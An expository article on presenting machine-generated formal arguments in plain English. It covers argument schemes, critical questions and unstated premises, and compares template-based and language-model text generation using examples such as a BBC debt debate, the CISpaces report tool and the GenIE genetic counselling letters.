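# Presenting machine-generated arguments in words: argument schemes, unstated premises and critical questions

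## What argument schemes, unstated premises and critical questions are

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program reaches conclusions by building arguments for and against them. The program represents each argument in a formal notation and works out which arguments survive the objections. Researchers have applied it to court cases, intelligence analysis and the results of clinical trials. The person who has to act on the conclusion, such as a doctor, must judge whether the reasoning is good but usually cannot read the notation.

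*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose built-in cases include *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American lawsuit over who owned a baseball. One line of the model for that case is `popov_qual_right => -hayashi_no_return`, which means that if Popov has a qualified right to possess the ball, then normally Hayashi has to return it. The minus sign negates "Hayashi does not have to return the ball", so anyone reading the raw line must work through a double negative before asking whether the rule is fair. The model contains 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the program builds 77 arguments and finds 24 attacks among them.

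ABDA-NL produces its English rules from templates, fixed sentences whose slots a program fills from a formal argument. It uses a language model (a neural network trained on text that can read and write natural language) only for other tasks, such as answering questions about the case or translating a user's plain English into a proposed rule.

Diagrams are the more common way to show such reasoning. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, argued that people need considerable training to draw and read diagrams, whereas most already have years of training in prose. They were proposing a direction for the field and ran no experiment to test this claim. But people who argue in ordinary language leave out much of what their arguments depend on, and they seldom point out where those arguments are weak. Argument schemes, unstated premises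 and critical questions are tools for recovering this missing information.

### Formal arguments, attacks and acceptance

In everyday speech an argument can be a quarrel. Logicians use the word more narrowly. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. A **formal argument** has the same parts in a form that a program can evaluate, with the inference written out as a rule. For example:

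- Premise: the weather report predicts rain today.
- Rule: if the report predicts rain, you should normally take an umbrella.
- Conclusion: you should take an umbrella.

The word "normally" makes this a **defeasible** rule, which means it usually holds but is open to exceptions and new evidence. A strict rule, such as "whoever owns two umbrellas owns an umbrella", has no exceptions. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), the standard catalogue of everyday argument patterns, Walton, Reed and Macagno describe a defeasible argument as one whose conclusion people can accept tentatively on the evidence so far but may have to retract later. They point out that such arguments are very common, including in science and in the courts, where expert testimony has become a dominant kind of evidence.

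An **attack** is a relation in which one argument contradicts another's premise, inference or conclusion. For example, the reply "That was yesterday's forecast" contradicts the premise of the umbrella argument. "You will be indoors all day" doesn't dispute the forecast, but it contradicts the inference by describing an exception to the rule. "Your umbrella is broken, so leave it at home" contradicts the conclusion. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) presents ASPIC+, a widely used framework that treats arguments as trees of strict and defeasible rules. Opponents can attack any premise that isn't an axiom and any step that uses a defeasible rule.

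The technical names for attacks can mislead readers because their meanings differ between papers. Bowers and colleagues use "undercut" for an attack on a rule, while Cerutti and colleagues use it for an attack on a premise. Stating what an attack contradicts is safer than relying on these names.

Once a program has the arguments and the attacks, it can give each argument an **acceptance status**: accepted, rejected or undecided. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, puts the usual idea in plain words: an argument stands if each of its attackers is defeated by an argument that stands. Suppose the only reply to the umbrella argument is that you will be indoors all day. The umbrella argument then falls. If someone adds that you have to walk to the office first, the reply falls and the umbrella argument stands again. Where two arguments attack each other and nothing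 breaks the tie, a cautious system leaves both undecided, though the exact rules differ between systems.

The program's overall picture is an **argument graph**, a network of statements or arguments linked by support and attack.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

Nothing so far says what kind of rule connects premises to a conclusion, or what could go wrong with it. An **argument scheme** supplies this. It is a named pattern of everyday reasoning with slots for its premises and conclusion. The most familiar one is argument from expert opinion. Walton and Reed (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, give it in several versions, the simplest of which comes to this:

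- Premise: E is an expert in a subject area that includes the statement A.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

A fuller version adds the rule that links the two premises to the conclusion: if an expert in a subject asserts something within that subject, it is plausibly true. The scheme then has the same form as the umbrella argument. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, reports Walton's view that in principle every defeasible scheme is a special case of the pattern "P; as a rule, if P then Q; so, presumably, Q". This is a large part of why schemes suit computers, since a program that can handle defeasible rules can handle schemes, provided someone specifies which scheme a given argument follows.

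Each scheme comes with **critical questions**, standard questions that probe where an argument of that kind can fail. Argument from expert opinion has six:

1. *Expertise.* How credible is E as an expert?
2. *Field.* Does A fall within the field that E knows?
3. *Opinion.* What exactly did E assert, and does it imply A?
4. *Trustworthiness.* Is E personally reliable, meaning unbiased, honest and careful?
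5. *Consistency.* Do other experts say things that agree with A?
6. *Backup evidence.* Does E have evidence for the assertion?

One bad answer to a critical question can ruin the argument. Walton and Reed take an example from a logic textbook in which a family physician, Dr Bradshaw, declares that certain exotic atoms hold the key to nuclear fusion at room temperature, and the speaker concludes that he must be right because of his expertise. Bradshaw may be an excellent doctor and honest, and he did make the claim. But the claim belongs to physics, so the answer to the field question is no, and his medical expertise lends it no support. The claim may still be true, but the listener has lost this reason for believing it.

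Their other textbook example has a different problem, which is mainly the speaker's trustworthiness. James W. Johnston, chairman of the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company, testified before Congress that tobacco is not addictive. He had a clear motive to say so, because admitting that it is addictive could have brought regulation that put his company out of business. This problem is hard to detect from the form of the argument and shows up only when somebody asks about bias, which is a good practical reason to keep a list of questions. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, similarly say that a critic with no counterargument ready can go through the list for clues about how to attack.

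An **open critical question** is a critical question that applies to an argument and that nobody has answered. According to Walton and Reed, a listener who asks one shifts the burden of proof back to the speaker, and the argument loses its force until the speaker answers successfully. An argument in which nobody has found a fault may therefore still have several open questions, and a reader would want to know that before relying on it.

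Critical questions and premises are not sharply distinct. The field question, for instance, largely repeats the scheme's first premise. Walton and Reed showed that all six questions could be rewritten as extra premises ("E is personally reliable as a source", and so on), leaving no need for a separate list. They preferred the short scheme with its list of questions because it keeps the core of the argument in view and helps people who tend to defer to experts find the right doubt to raise. The choice matters for a program that writes text, because it determines whether the program presents a gap as an unstated premise or an unanswered question.

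Arthur Hastings introduced the method of pairing schemes with critical questions in his 1963 doctoral thesis. The philosopher Douglas Walton did the most to develop it, beginning with a 1996 book of about two dozen defeasible schemes. The 2008 catalogue by Walton and colleagues lists sixty-five schemes.

Researchers now use these lists to question language models. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the main scheme in each response from a list that included expert opinion and established rule. The judge model then reworded that scheme's critical questions to fit the people and stakes of the dilemma, and the researchers put them to the model that had made the argument.

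### Unstated premises

An **enthymeme** is an argument with a premise or the conclusion left unstated. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, illustrate it with rain. Someone says "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella" and stops there. Write *r* for the prediction and *u* for taking an umbrella. In logic, *u* does not follow from *r* alone. It does follow from *r* together with *r → u*, "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella". That conditional is the **unstated premise**: the argument needs it, but nobody has expressed it. (Other writers call it an implicit premise.)

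No listener has trouble with this one, but a program does because it has only the statements that someone has entered. The logical test shows only that something is missing, not what the speaker had in mind, which might have been a more roundabout thought about not wanting to arrive at work wet.

Another way to find an unstated premise is to compare what the speaker said with a scheme, which lists the premises that an argument of a given kind should have. "My dentist says this tooth has to come out, so it does" fits the scheme for argument from expert opinion but leaves out the premise that dentists are experts on teeth, which hardly anyone would contest. If the speaker had said "my neighbour" instead, the missing premise would be that the neighbour is an expert on teeth, which is probably false.

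### The debt debate

A short exchange from a radio programme brings all of these ideas together. On 22 June 2012, in the middle of the European debt crisis, *The Moral Maze* on BBC Radio 4 discussed individual and national debt. Two of its guests were Claire Fox, from the Institute of Ideas, and Nick Dearden, director of the Jubilee Debt Campaign. An earlier collaboration between the BBC and argumentation researchers at Dundee had turned the discussion into an argument graph. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman took part of that graph as the running example for their 2017 paper and kept it in their 2019 revision. They number seven statements, here in paraphrase:

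| Label | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Fox | If we simply said we would write off debt, it might not help ordinary people. |
| T2 | Fox | There is no discipline in writing off debt. |
| T3 | Fox | In some ways people need that discipline, to save and to stay out of debt. |
| T4 | Dearden | An economy that is to run smoothly has to give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour. |
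| T5 | Dearden | South Korea, as it grew, at times used economic policy to encourage saving. |
| T6 | Dearden | We have in fact written off massive amounts of debt, which people only half realise. |
| T7 | Dearden | Those were not the debts of the people who most need relief. |

Fox put T1 to T3 partly as questions ("is there not a danger…"), and the graph treats them as assertions.

These statements yield four formal arguments. Cerutti and colleagues write each one as a pair, with the support first and the claim second. The support contains only the statements and rules that the argument needs. An arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

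- **a** = ⟨{T5, T5 → T4}, T4⟩. South Korea encouraged saving, so a smooth economy needs incentives for certain behaviour.
- **b** = ⟨{T4, T4 → T3}, T3⟩. A smooth economy needs such incentives, so people need the discipline to save.
- **c** = ⟨{T2, T3, T2 ∧ T3 → T1}, T1⟩. Writing off debt involves no discipline, and people need discipline, so writing off debt might not help them.
- **d** = ⟨{T6, T7, T6 ∧ T7 → ¬T3}, ¬T3⟩. We have written off massive debts, though not for those most in need, so it is not the case that people need that discipline.

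Argument d is the hardest to follow. Dearden never explicitly denied T3, so the analysts had to decide that his remarks counted against it. The reasoning is presumably that large debtors have received relief without showing any such discipline.

The attacks follow from the claims. Arguments b and d attack each other, because one concludes T3 and the other concludes its opposite. Argument d also attacks c, because c uses T3 as a premise. Nothing attacks a:

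> b ⇄ d → c

Argument a is therefore accepted whatever happens to the others. Whether b, c and d are accepted depends on how a system settles the tie between b and d.

The graph contains support as well as attack. The claim of a is a premise of b, and the claim of b is a premise of c, so one can join the three into a long argument that begins with South Korea and ends with Fox's warning about debt relief. This argument contains more than the shortest proof of T1 needs, so Cerutti and colleagues class it as an *approximate argument*, a looser category that allows surplus or missing premises.

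The chain, however, involves both speakers. The paper assigns c to Fox, and a and b to Dearden, who began his reply by partly agreeing with her. Argument b is therefore Dearden's reason for a statement that Fox made. Argument d rests on two more of Dearden's statements, so b and d are conflicting parts of his own answer. A reader who learned only that "b and d attack each other" would very likely think the conflict was between Fox and Dearden.

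The published graph also labels the inferences with schemes. Argument a is an argument from example, which moves from a particular case to a generalisation. One of its critical questions asks whether the claim about the case is true, here whether South Korea really did encourage saving. Argument b carries the label "established rule". Aberdein sets out that scheme in full, following the 2008 catalogue, and in slightly simplified form it runs:

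- Major premise: if doing A is the established rule for someone, then that person must do A, unless the case is an exception.
- Minor premise: doing A is the established rule for this person.
- Conclusion: this person must do A.

The fit with b is rough but recognisable. T4, which says what one *has to* encourage, takes the place of the major premise, and T3, which says what people need to do, takes the place of the conclusion. Neither speaker stated the minor premise, that disciplined saving is the established rule for the people they were discussing. Cerutti and colleagues note that the formal version leaves this premise implicit too.

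A program that checks only derivations would not detect the omission. The umbrella enthymeme fails such a check until someone adds the missing conditional, but argument b passes because the analysts had already written the rule T4 → T3 into its support, and T3 follows from T4 and that rule. Comparing b with the scheme it is supposed to follow reveals the gap. What a program should write about the gap depends on the **communicative goal**, meaning what the text is supposed to do for its reader. A text for someone improving the argument may need to flag the gap, while a report of the broadcast might reasonably assume the premise.

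The scheme also has three critical questions: does the rule really require the action, does another established rule conflict with it or override it, and is the case an exception? In the excerpt, neither Fox nor Dearden answers any of them for b. Dearden's remark about the people who most need relief comes close to addressing the last question, since hardship is an obvious ground for an exception, but he does not use it to argue for one, and the graph records it as a premise of d.

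## Turning a formal argument into text

Argument b of the debt debate has three parts: a premise, T4 (to run smoothly, an economy must give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour); a rule, T4 → T3; and a claim, T3 (people need the discipline to save). To put b into English, a program must decide which parts to mention, how to order them and which words to put between them. These choices affect what a reader can check.

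### The stages of text generation

Natural language generation is the study of programs that write text from data. Cerutti and colleagues apply its standard three-stage process to formal arguments. In document planning, the program selects the content and orders it. In microplanning, it groups the content into sentences and chooses the words, including how to refer to people and things. In realisation, it produces the finished text with its grammar, punctuation and layout. The program also needs a communicative goal, a description of its audience and a record of what it has already told them, although Cerutti and colleagues leave the audience and the record out of their examples.

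Argument b passes through these stages as follows:

1. *Choosing content.* T4 and T3 go in. The rule gets no sentence of its own, because "if an economy needs incentives, then people need discipline" would largely repeat the other two.
2. *Ordering.* The program puts the premise before the claim.
3. *Joining sentences.* Both statements are fairly long, so they stay separate.
4. *Choosing words.* Something has to stand in for the rule, and the program picks "therefore".
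5. *Producing the text.* The program adds capitals and punctuation and makes the verbs agree with their subjects.

With the speakers' wording tidied up, the result is:

> An economy that is to run smoothly has to give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour. Therefore, people need the discipline to save.

The reader sees two of the three parts in full, but the rule, which is probably the most disputable part, appears only as the word "therefore". Someone might accept that economies need incentives and still deny that this shows anything about personal discipline. To raise that objection, they have to notice that "therefore" stands for a rule that an analyst wrote down.

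### Premises first or conclusion first

The program could also have started with the claim:

> People need the discipline to save. Indeed, an economy that is to run smoothly has to give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour.

Cerutti and colleagues call the premises-first order "forward writing" and the conclusion-first order "backward writing". Without a connective, either order reads as two separate opinions. "Therefore" marks what follows as a conclusion drawn from what precedes. "Indeed" marks what follows as support for what precedes, but less clearly than "because" would, since English speakers also use "indeed" to repeat a point with more force.

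The phrase "for example" shows both that one statement supports another and what kind of support it gives. Cerutti and colleagues use "e.g." to attach T5, the statement about South Korea, to T4, which tells the reader that this is an argument from example. The reader then knows to ask whether South Korea really did encourage saving, and whether one country is enough to support T4.

A program can derive some of these words from the form of the inference. The model in Reed's *Building Monologue* generates conclusion markers such as "so" and "therefore" this way, as well as the "but" that often accompanies modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". However, none of these words shows whether a rule is defeasible. "Therefore" suits a mathematical proof as well as it suits the debt debate. To show that a rule is defeasible, the program has to write something like "so,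 presumably".

In all three experiments in *Constructing representations of arguments* (Britt and Larson, 2003), people read simple two-clause arguments faster when the claim came before the reason, whether or not the reason began with a subordinating conjunction such as "because". This gives some support to putting the conclusion first for busy readers. But the experiments tested reading and recall, so they don't show whether this order helps readers notice a bad argument.

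### Joining several arguments and leaving things out

The simplest way to present the four arguments in the debt debate is to write out each one and then list the attacks. This is accurate but tedious, since T3 and T4 would each appear twice, once as a claim and once as a premise.

Cerutti and colleagues prefer to merge arguments that depend on one another. The program adds links to the graph wherever one argument's claim serves as another's premise, finds the chain a, b, c, and writes it as a single line of reasoning. In conclusion-first order, the chain and the opposing argument d come out like this:

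> T1. Indeed, T2 and T3. Indeed, T4, e.g. T5. However, T6 and T7.

Each statement now appears only once, but the merged text never states the claim of argument d, that people do *not* need the discipline to save. Readers have to infer both the rule and this conclusion from "However". Because that word comes directly after the remark about South Korea, they may well take the remarks about written-off debts as an objection to that remark, when in the formal argument they count against T3. Repeating the disputed statement would fix this, as in "However, there is a reason to doubt that people need this discipline".

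The merged text also does not show that the chain mixes Fox's statements with Dearden's. Cerutti and colleagues leave open how a program should show who said what and how it should order several lines of reasoning. They suggest that the lines could be ordered by length or by the number of attacks they receive.

Merging raises the question of how much to include. An approximate argument can be anything from the unsupported claim T1 to the full chain back to South Korea, and a true premise can still be a distraction. Cerutti and colleagues therefore propose a test of relevance, adapted from Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Extra material is relevant to an argument if it has any tendency to make the conclusion more or less probable and adds information that might advance the debate. They argue that South Korea passes this test as an addition to argument b.

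They call this definition loose, and the first condition seems to exclude nothing from a graph in which every statement already supports or attacks another. Most of the selection therefore depends on the second condition. Applying it requires knowing what the reader already knows and what the dispute is about, both of which Cerutti and colleagues set aside.

Reed's model takes the audience into account. It first collects all the support its knowledge base can supply for the conclusion, then prunes it. It can keep only the strongest supports for each claim, or limit the length of a chain of reasons, more tightly for a speech than for a written text. It can also drop weak replies to an opponent, because psychological research that Reed cites found that weak refutations usually harm the case they are meant to help. It can leave premises unstated too, and does so more readily when the audience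 follows arguments well, is not very sceptical, and is known to believe the premise or at least not to disbelieve it.

Reed assumes that the writer wants to persuade, and these rules suit that goal better than they suit a reader who wants to check the argument. Keeping a premise that the hearer is likely to reject helps both, since that is where the argument needs defending. But removing the weakest supports makes a case look more uniformly strong than it is, and a premise that everyone in the audience believes may still be false.

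### Why stored statements must stand alone

The examples above use tidied versions of what Fox and Dearden said. The published ones use the speakers' original words, and Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that the results are awkward. Fox's T3 includes the phrase "you need that discipline, don't you", which makes sense only after her previous sentence. When a program presents argument b by itself, "that discipline" refers to nothing, or appears to refer to the incentives in T4. Dearden's T7 begins with "But", so joining it to T6 produces "and But it certainly isn't the debts of the people who most need it".

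Cerutti and colleagues conclude that each stored item should be a single proposition in a form that doesn't depend on any surrounding text. The program can then place it first, last or in the middle. For T3 this means replacing "that discipline" with a description of the discipline, and the question with an assertion. For T7 it means dropping "But", since the program has to supply its own connectives, and spelling out that "it" is relief from debt. The statements then join without difficulty:

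> Writing off debt might not help ordinary people, because it involves no discipline, and people need discipline to save and to stay out of debt.

The problem involves meaning as well as grammar. In a paper in the proceedings of *The 12th Workshop on Computational Models of Natural Argument* (Grasso, Green and Reed, 2012), Helmut Horacek examined a small online debate about taxing household rubbish. One participant had entered "Professor Resicke is not objective", presumably meaning that he is not objective about recycling, since he owns a recycling company. Stored without that restriction, the statement could undermine anything he says. Other entries had the wrong logical role. Participants entered "Paying tax for garbage increases recycling" and "Recycling more is good" as the same sort of argument, though the first works as a rule and the second as a fact.

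Horacek doubted that either users or programs could correct such entries alone, and proposed that the program ask the user short questions, such as whether a new argument is equivalent to an existing one or needs its context spelled out. This makes more work for the person entering the argument, and Cerutti and colleagues also warn that untrained users may find self-contained propositions unnatural to write. But if the context is left out when the statement is entered, the program or the reader must guess it later.

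### From predicates to a sentence about Mary

When an argument's scheme is known, a program can use a template written for that scheme. Panisson and Trajano illustrate this in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents* with a scheme called "role to know", which is related to argument from expert opinion. Under this scheme, roughly, if someone's role gives them knowledge of a subject, we should normally believe what they assert about it.

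The program stores the scheme as a defeasible rule made of predicates, which are statements with slots for variables. To build an argument, it searches for known facts that match the premises and gives each variable a value, which is called variable binding. Here *Agent* becomes Mary, *Role* becomes doctor, *Domain* becomes cancer, and *Conclusion* becomes the statement that smoking causes cancer. A variable must have the same value wherever it occurs, so the program can't combine Mary's job with somebody else's assertion. The program then inserts these values into the template.

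| Part of the scheme | After binding | Words in the template |
|---|---|---|
| `role(Agent, Role)` | `role(mary, doctor)` | ⟨Agent⟩ is a ⟨Role⟩ |
| `role_to_know(Role, Domain)` | `role_to_know(doctor, cancer)` | and ⟨Role⟩s know about ⟨Domain⟩ |
| `asserts(Agent, Conclusion)` | `asserts(mary, causes(smoking, cancer))` | ⟨Agent⟩ asserts that ⟨Conclusion⟩ |
| `about(Conclusion, Domain)` | `about(causes(smoking, cancer), cancer)` | (none) |
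| `⇒ Conclusion` | `⇒ causes(smoking, cancer)` | therefore, we should believe that ⟨Conclusion⟩ |

The text begins "Mary is a doctor, and doctors know about cancer", then gives Mary's assertion, and ends with "we should believe that smoking causes cancer". It reads well and follows the formal argument closely, with two exceptions. The double arrow stands for a defeasible rule, but the English has no "normally" or "presumably". The template also omits the fourth premise, that the assertion falls within the subject Mary knows about.

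The omission does no harm in Mary's case, because a claim about what causes cancer is obviously about cancer. It would matter a good deal in the case of Dr Bradshaw, the physician who made a claim about nuclear fusion. If someone had wrongly recorded that claim as belonging to medicine, the program would build the argument and print a sentence that left out the false premise.

The template also depends on wording that is not in the table. Another rule has to turn `causes(smoking, cancer)` into "smoking causes cancer". Adding "s" to form a plural works for "doctor" but not for "witness".

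Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues extended the method to about 73 schemes in *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). They took 22 general schemes from the 2008 catalogue, 40 from work on allocating hospital beds and 11 from work on legal reasoning. Each scheme has its own template and a small procedure for filling it in. To explain a conclusion that rests on several arguments, the program translates them one at a time and joins the results.

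The demonstration uses an invented murder trial. John is accused of killing Joana, who had seen him steal a chicken. One witness, Scarlett, says he did it. Another, Laura, says he didn't, but the program rejects her testimony as biased because she is married to John. The output is understandable but rough. For instance, the description of John's motive includes the words "as a motive to committed joana's murder", because the phrase inserted after "to" is already in the past tense.

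More seriously, the printed explanation states that Laura has no credibility on the matter but omits the reason, which is that she is married to the defendant. The marriage appears in the argument diagram and decides the case, but a judge reading only the text could not ask whether being married to the defendant is enough to disregard a witness entirely.

### The CISpaces.org report generator

*CISpaces.org* (Cerutti, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes a web tool of the same name for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws a graph of facts and claims, joined by "Pro" links for inferences and "Con" links for conflicts. The program translates the graph into ASPIC+ arguments and finds the largest sets of arguments that do not conflict with one another and that counter every attack on them. It presents each set to the analyst as a hypothesis. It also writes a report, because the commanders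 who receive the analysis may have no training in such graphs.

The program writes its report from templates because its readers are used to highly structured documents. It puts the conclusion first so that someone skimming the start of each line will catch the main point. To build a chain, it follows a simple heuristic of stating a conclusion and the last step that led to it, joined by "because", then doing the same for the supporting statement until it reaches information from outside. The report opens with conclusions for which some argument survives in every hypothesis, continues with what each hypothesis adds, and closes with a list of the information received.

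The published example concerns a virus outbreak in a fictional place called Squirrel City, where an analyst has to find a safe route for evacuating British nationals. The first hypothesis runs, in paraphrase:

- The evacuation route through the airport tunnel is blocked, because rioting has closed the road that leads there.
- Riots block that road because they are moving towards the airport.
- Riots are moving towards the airport because people are rioting downtown (information received).

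This is quick to read, and each line can be questioned separately. A comparison with the analyst's graph shows what it costs.

The report gives only one reason to believe that the virus is spreading downtown, a media report. The graph also contains a second reason, an unexpected peak in hospital emergency admissions. Together they make a much stronger case than either alone, and a commander deciding how far to trust the claim would want to know about both.

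The report also uses "because" for every kind of inference, although the graph labels some links with schemes that distinguish a causal inference from one that relies on a source. The word suits the statement that residents are frightened because the virus is spreading, since the spread causes the fear. But the report also contains "Virus spreading downtown because [info received] Media report virus outbreak", which literally means that the media reports caused the virus to spread. "According to media reports" would have been better English and a more accurate description of the inference.

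The text also leaves out the conflicts between claims. In the graph, the claim that the riots are moving towards the airport conflicts with the claim that they are moving towards the port. The first hypothesis includes the airport claim without mentioning this conflict, so readers have to compare the hypotheses to see which claims conflict.

The report's most consequential omission is that its opening list of things there is reason to believe doesn't mention that the tunnel route is blocked. All three hypotheses include this conclusion, so on the analyst's evidence the route is blocked whichever hypothesis is right. But the list includes only conclusions with at least one argument that survives in every hypothesis. The graph contains two separate arguments for the blockage, one about rioters and one about people fleeing, and neither survives in all three. Cerutti and colleagues point out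 this feature themselves. The list is technically correct, but the blockage is the most useful finding for someone planning an evacuation and should appear there.

They put the received information last because, they say, it is probably well established already. This reason fits poorly with their example, which they built from about 400 Twitter posts from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, replacing the flood with a virus and riots. As they note, some posts from that storm falsely reported flooding at the New York Stock Exchange. The tool links each extracted claim to the original post, but in the chains of reasoning the source appears only as "info received".

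*A Tool to Highlight Weaknesses and Strengthen Cases* (Cerutti, Norman and Toniolo, 2018) later applied the tool, with the same report design, to legal analysis, including a brief to an international criminal court on whether Radovan Karadžić had the intent required for genocide at Srebrenica. It justifies the concise, conclusion-first style by the needs of lawyers and judges, much as the earlier paper justified it by the needs of analysts and commanders. A commander with minutes to act may reasonably prefer a short chain of reasons, but it is less clear that a judge would.

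### Green's letters for patients

Some earlier work was aimed at readers who know little about the subject. In *Generation of Biomedical Arguments for Lay Readers* (2006), Green designed a program to write genetic counselling documents. The design keeps the medical facts, the patterns of argument and the conventions of the document in separate components. *Natural language generation of biomedical argumentation for lay audiences* (2011) describes the resulting prototype, the GenIE Assistant, which drafts the letter that a genetic counsellor sends to a family after meeting them. The letter gives the diagnosis and the reasons for it.

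GenIE represents each argument as *data* (facts about this patient), a *warrant* (the general principle that connects the data to the claim) and a *claim*. Take a child with cystic fibrosis, a disease that appears when both copies of a gene called CFTR are faulty. The program can argue as follows that the mother carries the fault without being ill:

- A child inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and this child has two faulty copies. So the mother has at least one.
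- People with two faulty copies show symptoms, and the mother has none. So she does not have two.
- She therefore has exactly one.

In the letter, "thus" introduces the intermediate conclusions and "therefore" introduces the main one, so the connective also shows which stage the argument has reached. The final sentence is hedged, stating that the mother "could have" one changed copy.

GenIE usually states the warrant in a separate sentence, whereas the text of argument b only implied the rule with "therefore". The difference makes sense because GenIE's readers are parents, who cannot be expected to supply the laws of inheritance themselves and could not follow the reasoning without them, let alone question it.

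GenIE's ordering of an argument's parts draws on how counsellors write. In four letters analysed in detail, the data came before the claim whenever both were explicit. GenIE follows that order and puts the warrant before both as background. The counsellors also left many claims unstated, particularly painful ones, such as that a parent had passed on a mutation, in keeping with professional advice to soften bad news. GenIE does not imitate this, because it is meant to make the argument visible.

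Stating everything makes the letter repetitive, so a component called the argument presenter removes material that the reader has just seen. If two consecutive arguments apply the same warrant to different people, the presenter drops the warrant from the second and begins it with "similarly". After the argument about the mother, the letter gives only the father's details and the conclusion about him. This is more careful than dropping premises on the assumption that the reader accepts them, because the missing premise is still on the page and "similarly" points the reader back to it.

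To test the letters, the researchers asked 17 students who had taken genetics courses to each edit one so that people without a medical background could understand it. Some received a GenIE letter and others a letter on the same case by a professional counsellor. The students made an average of 29.6 edits to GenIE's cystic fibrosis letter and 15.5 to the counsellor's. For the letters on achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, the averages were 20.75 and 13.

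The students made fewer additions to GenIE's letters than to the counsellor's (0.8 against 2.75 for cystic fibrosis, and 1 against 2 for achondroplasia). But they deleted an average of 8.2 and 3 clauses from GenIE's letters and none from the counsellor's, mostly because a fact or claim had already appeared. GenIE's letters therefore had enough content but repeated too much of it. Only four or five students edited each letter, and none of them was a patient, so the study is better evidence about editing than about whether families would understand the argument.

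Interactive GenIE, a second prototype, leaves more of the selection to users, who can request arguments for or against a claim and then ask for the reasons behind any part of them. It also shows the conditions under which each argument applies, for instance that nothing else explains the symptom. The letter-writing version checks those conditions before producing an argument but doesn't print them as questions. According to a later overview of Green's projects, the argument generator also became the core of GAIL, a teaching program that compares students' arguments about genetics cases with its own and gives the students feedback.

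### Templates and language models

Language models could do much of this work, and they are clearly more fluent. They would not write "a motive to committed", and they can turn a list of repetitive clauses into a readable paragraph.

A language model can also put an unfamiliar scheme into words without preparation, whereas someone has to write each template and the wording of each predicate that fills it. GenIE's argument patterns carry over to new diseases unchanged, but it had vocabulary only for its test cases, and there are more than 4,500 single-gene disorders of the kind it was meant to handle.

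Templates are more predictable than language models because a template always turns the same formal argument into the same sentence. A person can therefore inspect a template once and learn something about every text it will produce. Anyone who compares the role-to-know template with its scheme will see that the fourth premise is missing and can restore it in all future texts by adding a clause. A language model might include the premise for Mary and leave it out for Bradshaw, or change "presumably" to "certainly", so someone has to check each new text.

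Panisson and Trajano favour a combination in which language models handle human language and a symbolic system does the reasoning. They value the models' command of language but note that the models are opaque and lack formal guarantees. The tests they report mostly cover turning people's arguments into formal ones, so they do not show how faithfully a model puts a formal argument into words.

The two methods can also be combined in the writing itself. A language model could draft the templates, and a person could correct and approve each one before use. This would speed up template writing, which is the slow part, and keep the final text predictable. The model could instead smooth the finished text, which improves the style more but risks changing the argument every time.

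## Finding the premises an argument leaves out

A template can express only what the formal argument contains. If nobody entered the premise that dentists are experts on teeth, no template will print it, and the reader has no sentence to object to. Such gaps are common. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, ran a reconstruction program on 2,850 arguments from sources such as newspaper debates, debating handbooks and language models. On average, about 41% of the premises in a reconstructed argument were unstated in the original text. The figure depends on which premises the program added, but it suggests that a reader who sees only the stated premises may miss much of the argument.

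Programs look for missing premises in three main ways. They compare the argument with a scheme, search a store of known statements for ones that complete the inference, or use a language model to generate candidates and test them with a logical reasoner.

### Comparing the argument with a scheme

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had people apply the scheme method by hand to 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. One tweet mocks the "proven" science behind the covid vaccine and adds: "Birx says it wasn't proven, it was just hope." (Deborah Birx coordinated the White House response to the pandemic in 2020.) The method works through it as follows:

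1. *Separate the premise from the conclusion.* The premise is that Birx says nobody had proved that the vaccine would prevent infection and transmission. The conclusion is that nobody had proved it.
2. *Choose a scheme.* Argument from position to know has two premises, that a source S is in a position to know about a subject D and that S asserts A about D. It concludes that A is true.
3. *Put the stated parts into the slots.* Birx is S, vaccines are D, and her remark supplies A.
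4. *List the empty slots.* Nothing in the tweet matches the premise that S is in a position to know about D. With the values from the previous step, it becomes "Birx is in a position to know about vaccines".

The same steps can recover a missing conclusion. Another tweet presents stopping people smugglers as desirable and the British government's New Plan for Immigration as a way to stop them. These are the premises of an argument from goal, and the unstated conclusion is that we should support the plan.

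Most of the risk lies in choosing the scheme, because different schemes require different premises. In the debt debate, argument b lacks a premise about an established rule only because the published graph assigns it a scheme that requires one. One could also read b as an argument from goal, with a smoothly running economy as the goal and disciplined saving as the means. The missing premise would then be that disciplined saving helps an economy run smoothly, which Dearden seems much more likely to have assumed.

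Filling the slots can also take guesswork. Panisson and Trajano describe a method in which a language model chooses the scheme, infers the missing parts and writes out the complete formal argument. In their example, the input contains only Mary's assertion that smoking causes cancer and the conclusion that we should therefore believe it. The model returns the full role-to-know argument, in which Mary is a doctor and doctors know about cancer. The scheme requires Mary to have some relevant role, but the input doesn't specify whether she is a doctor, a nurse or a cancer researcher. A program that printed the model's guess without labelling it as one would mislead the reader.

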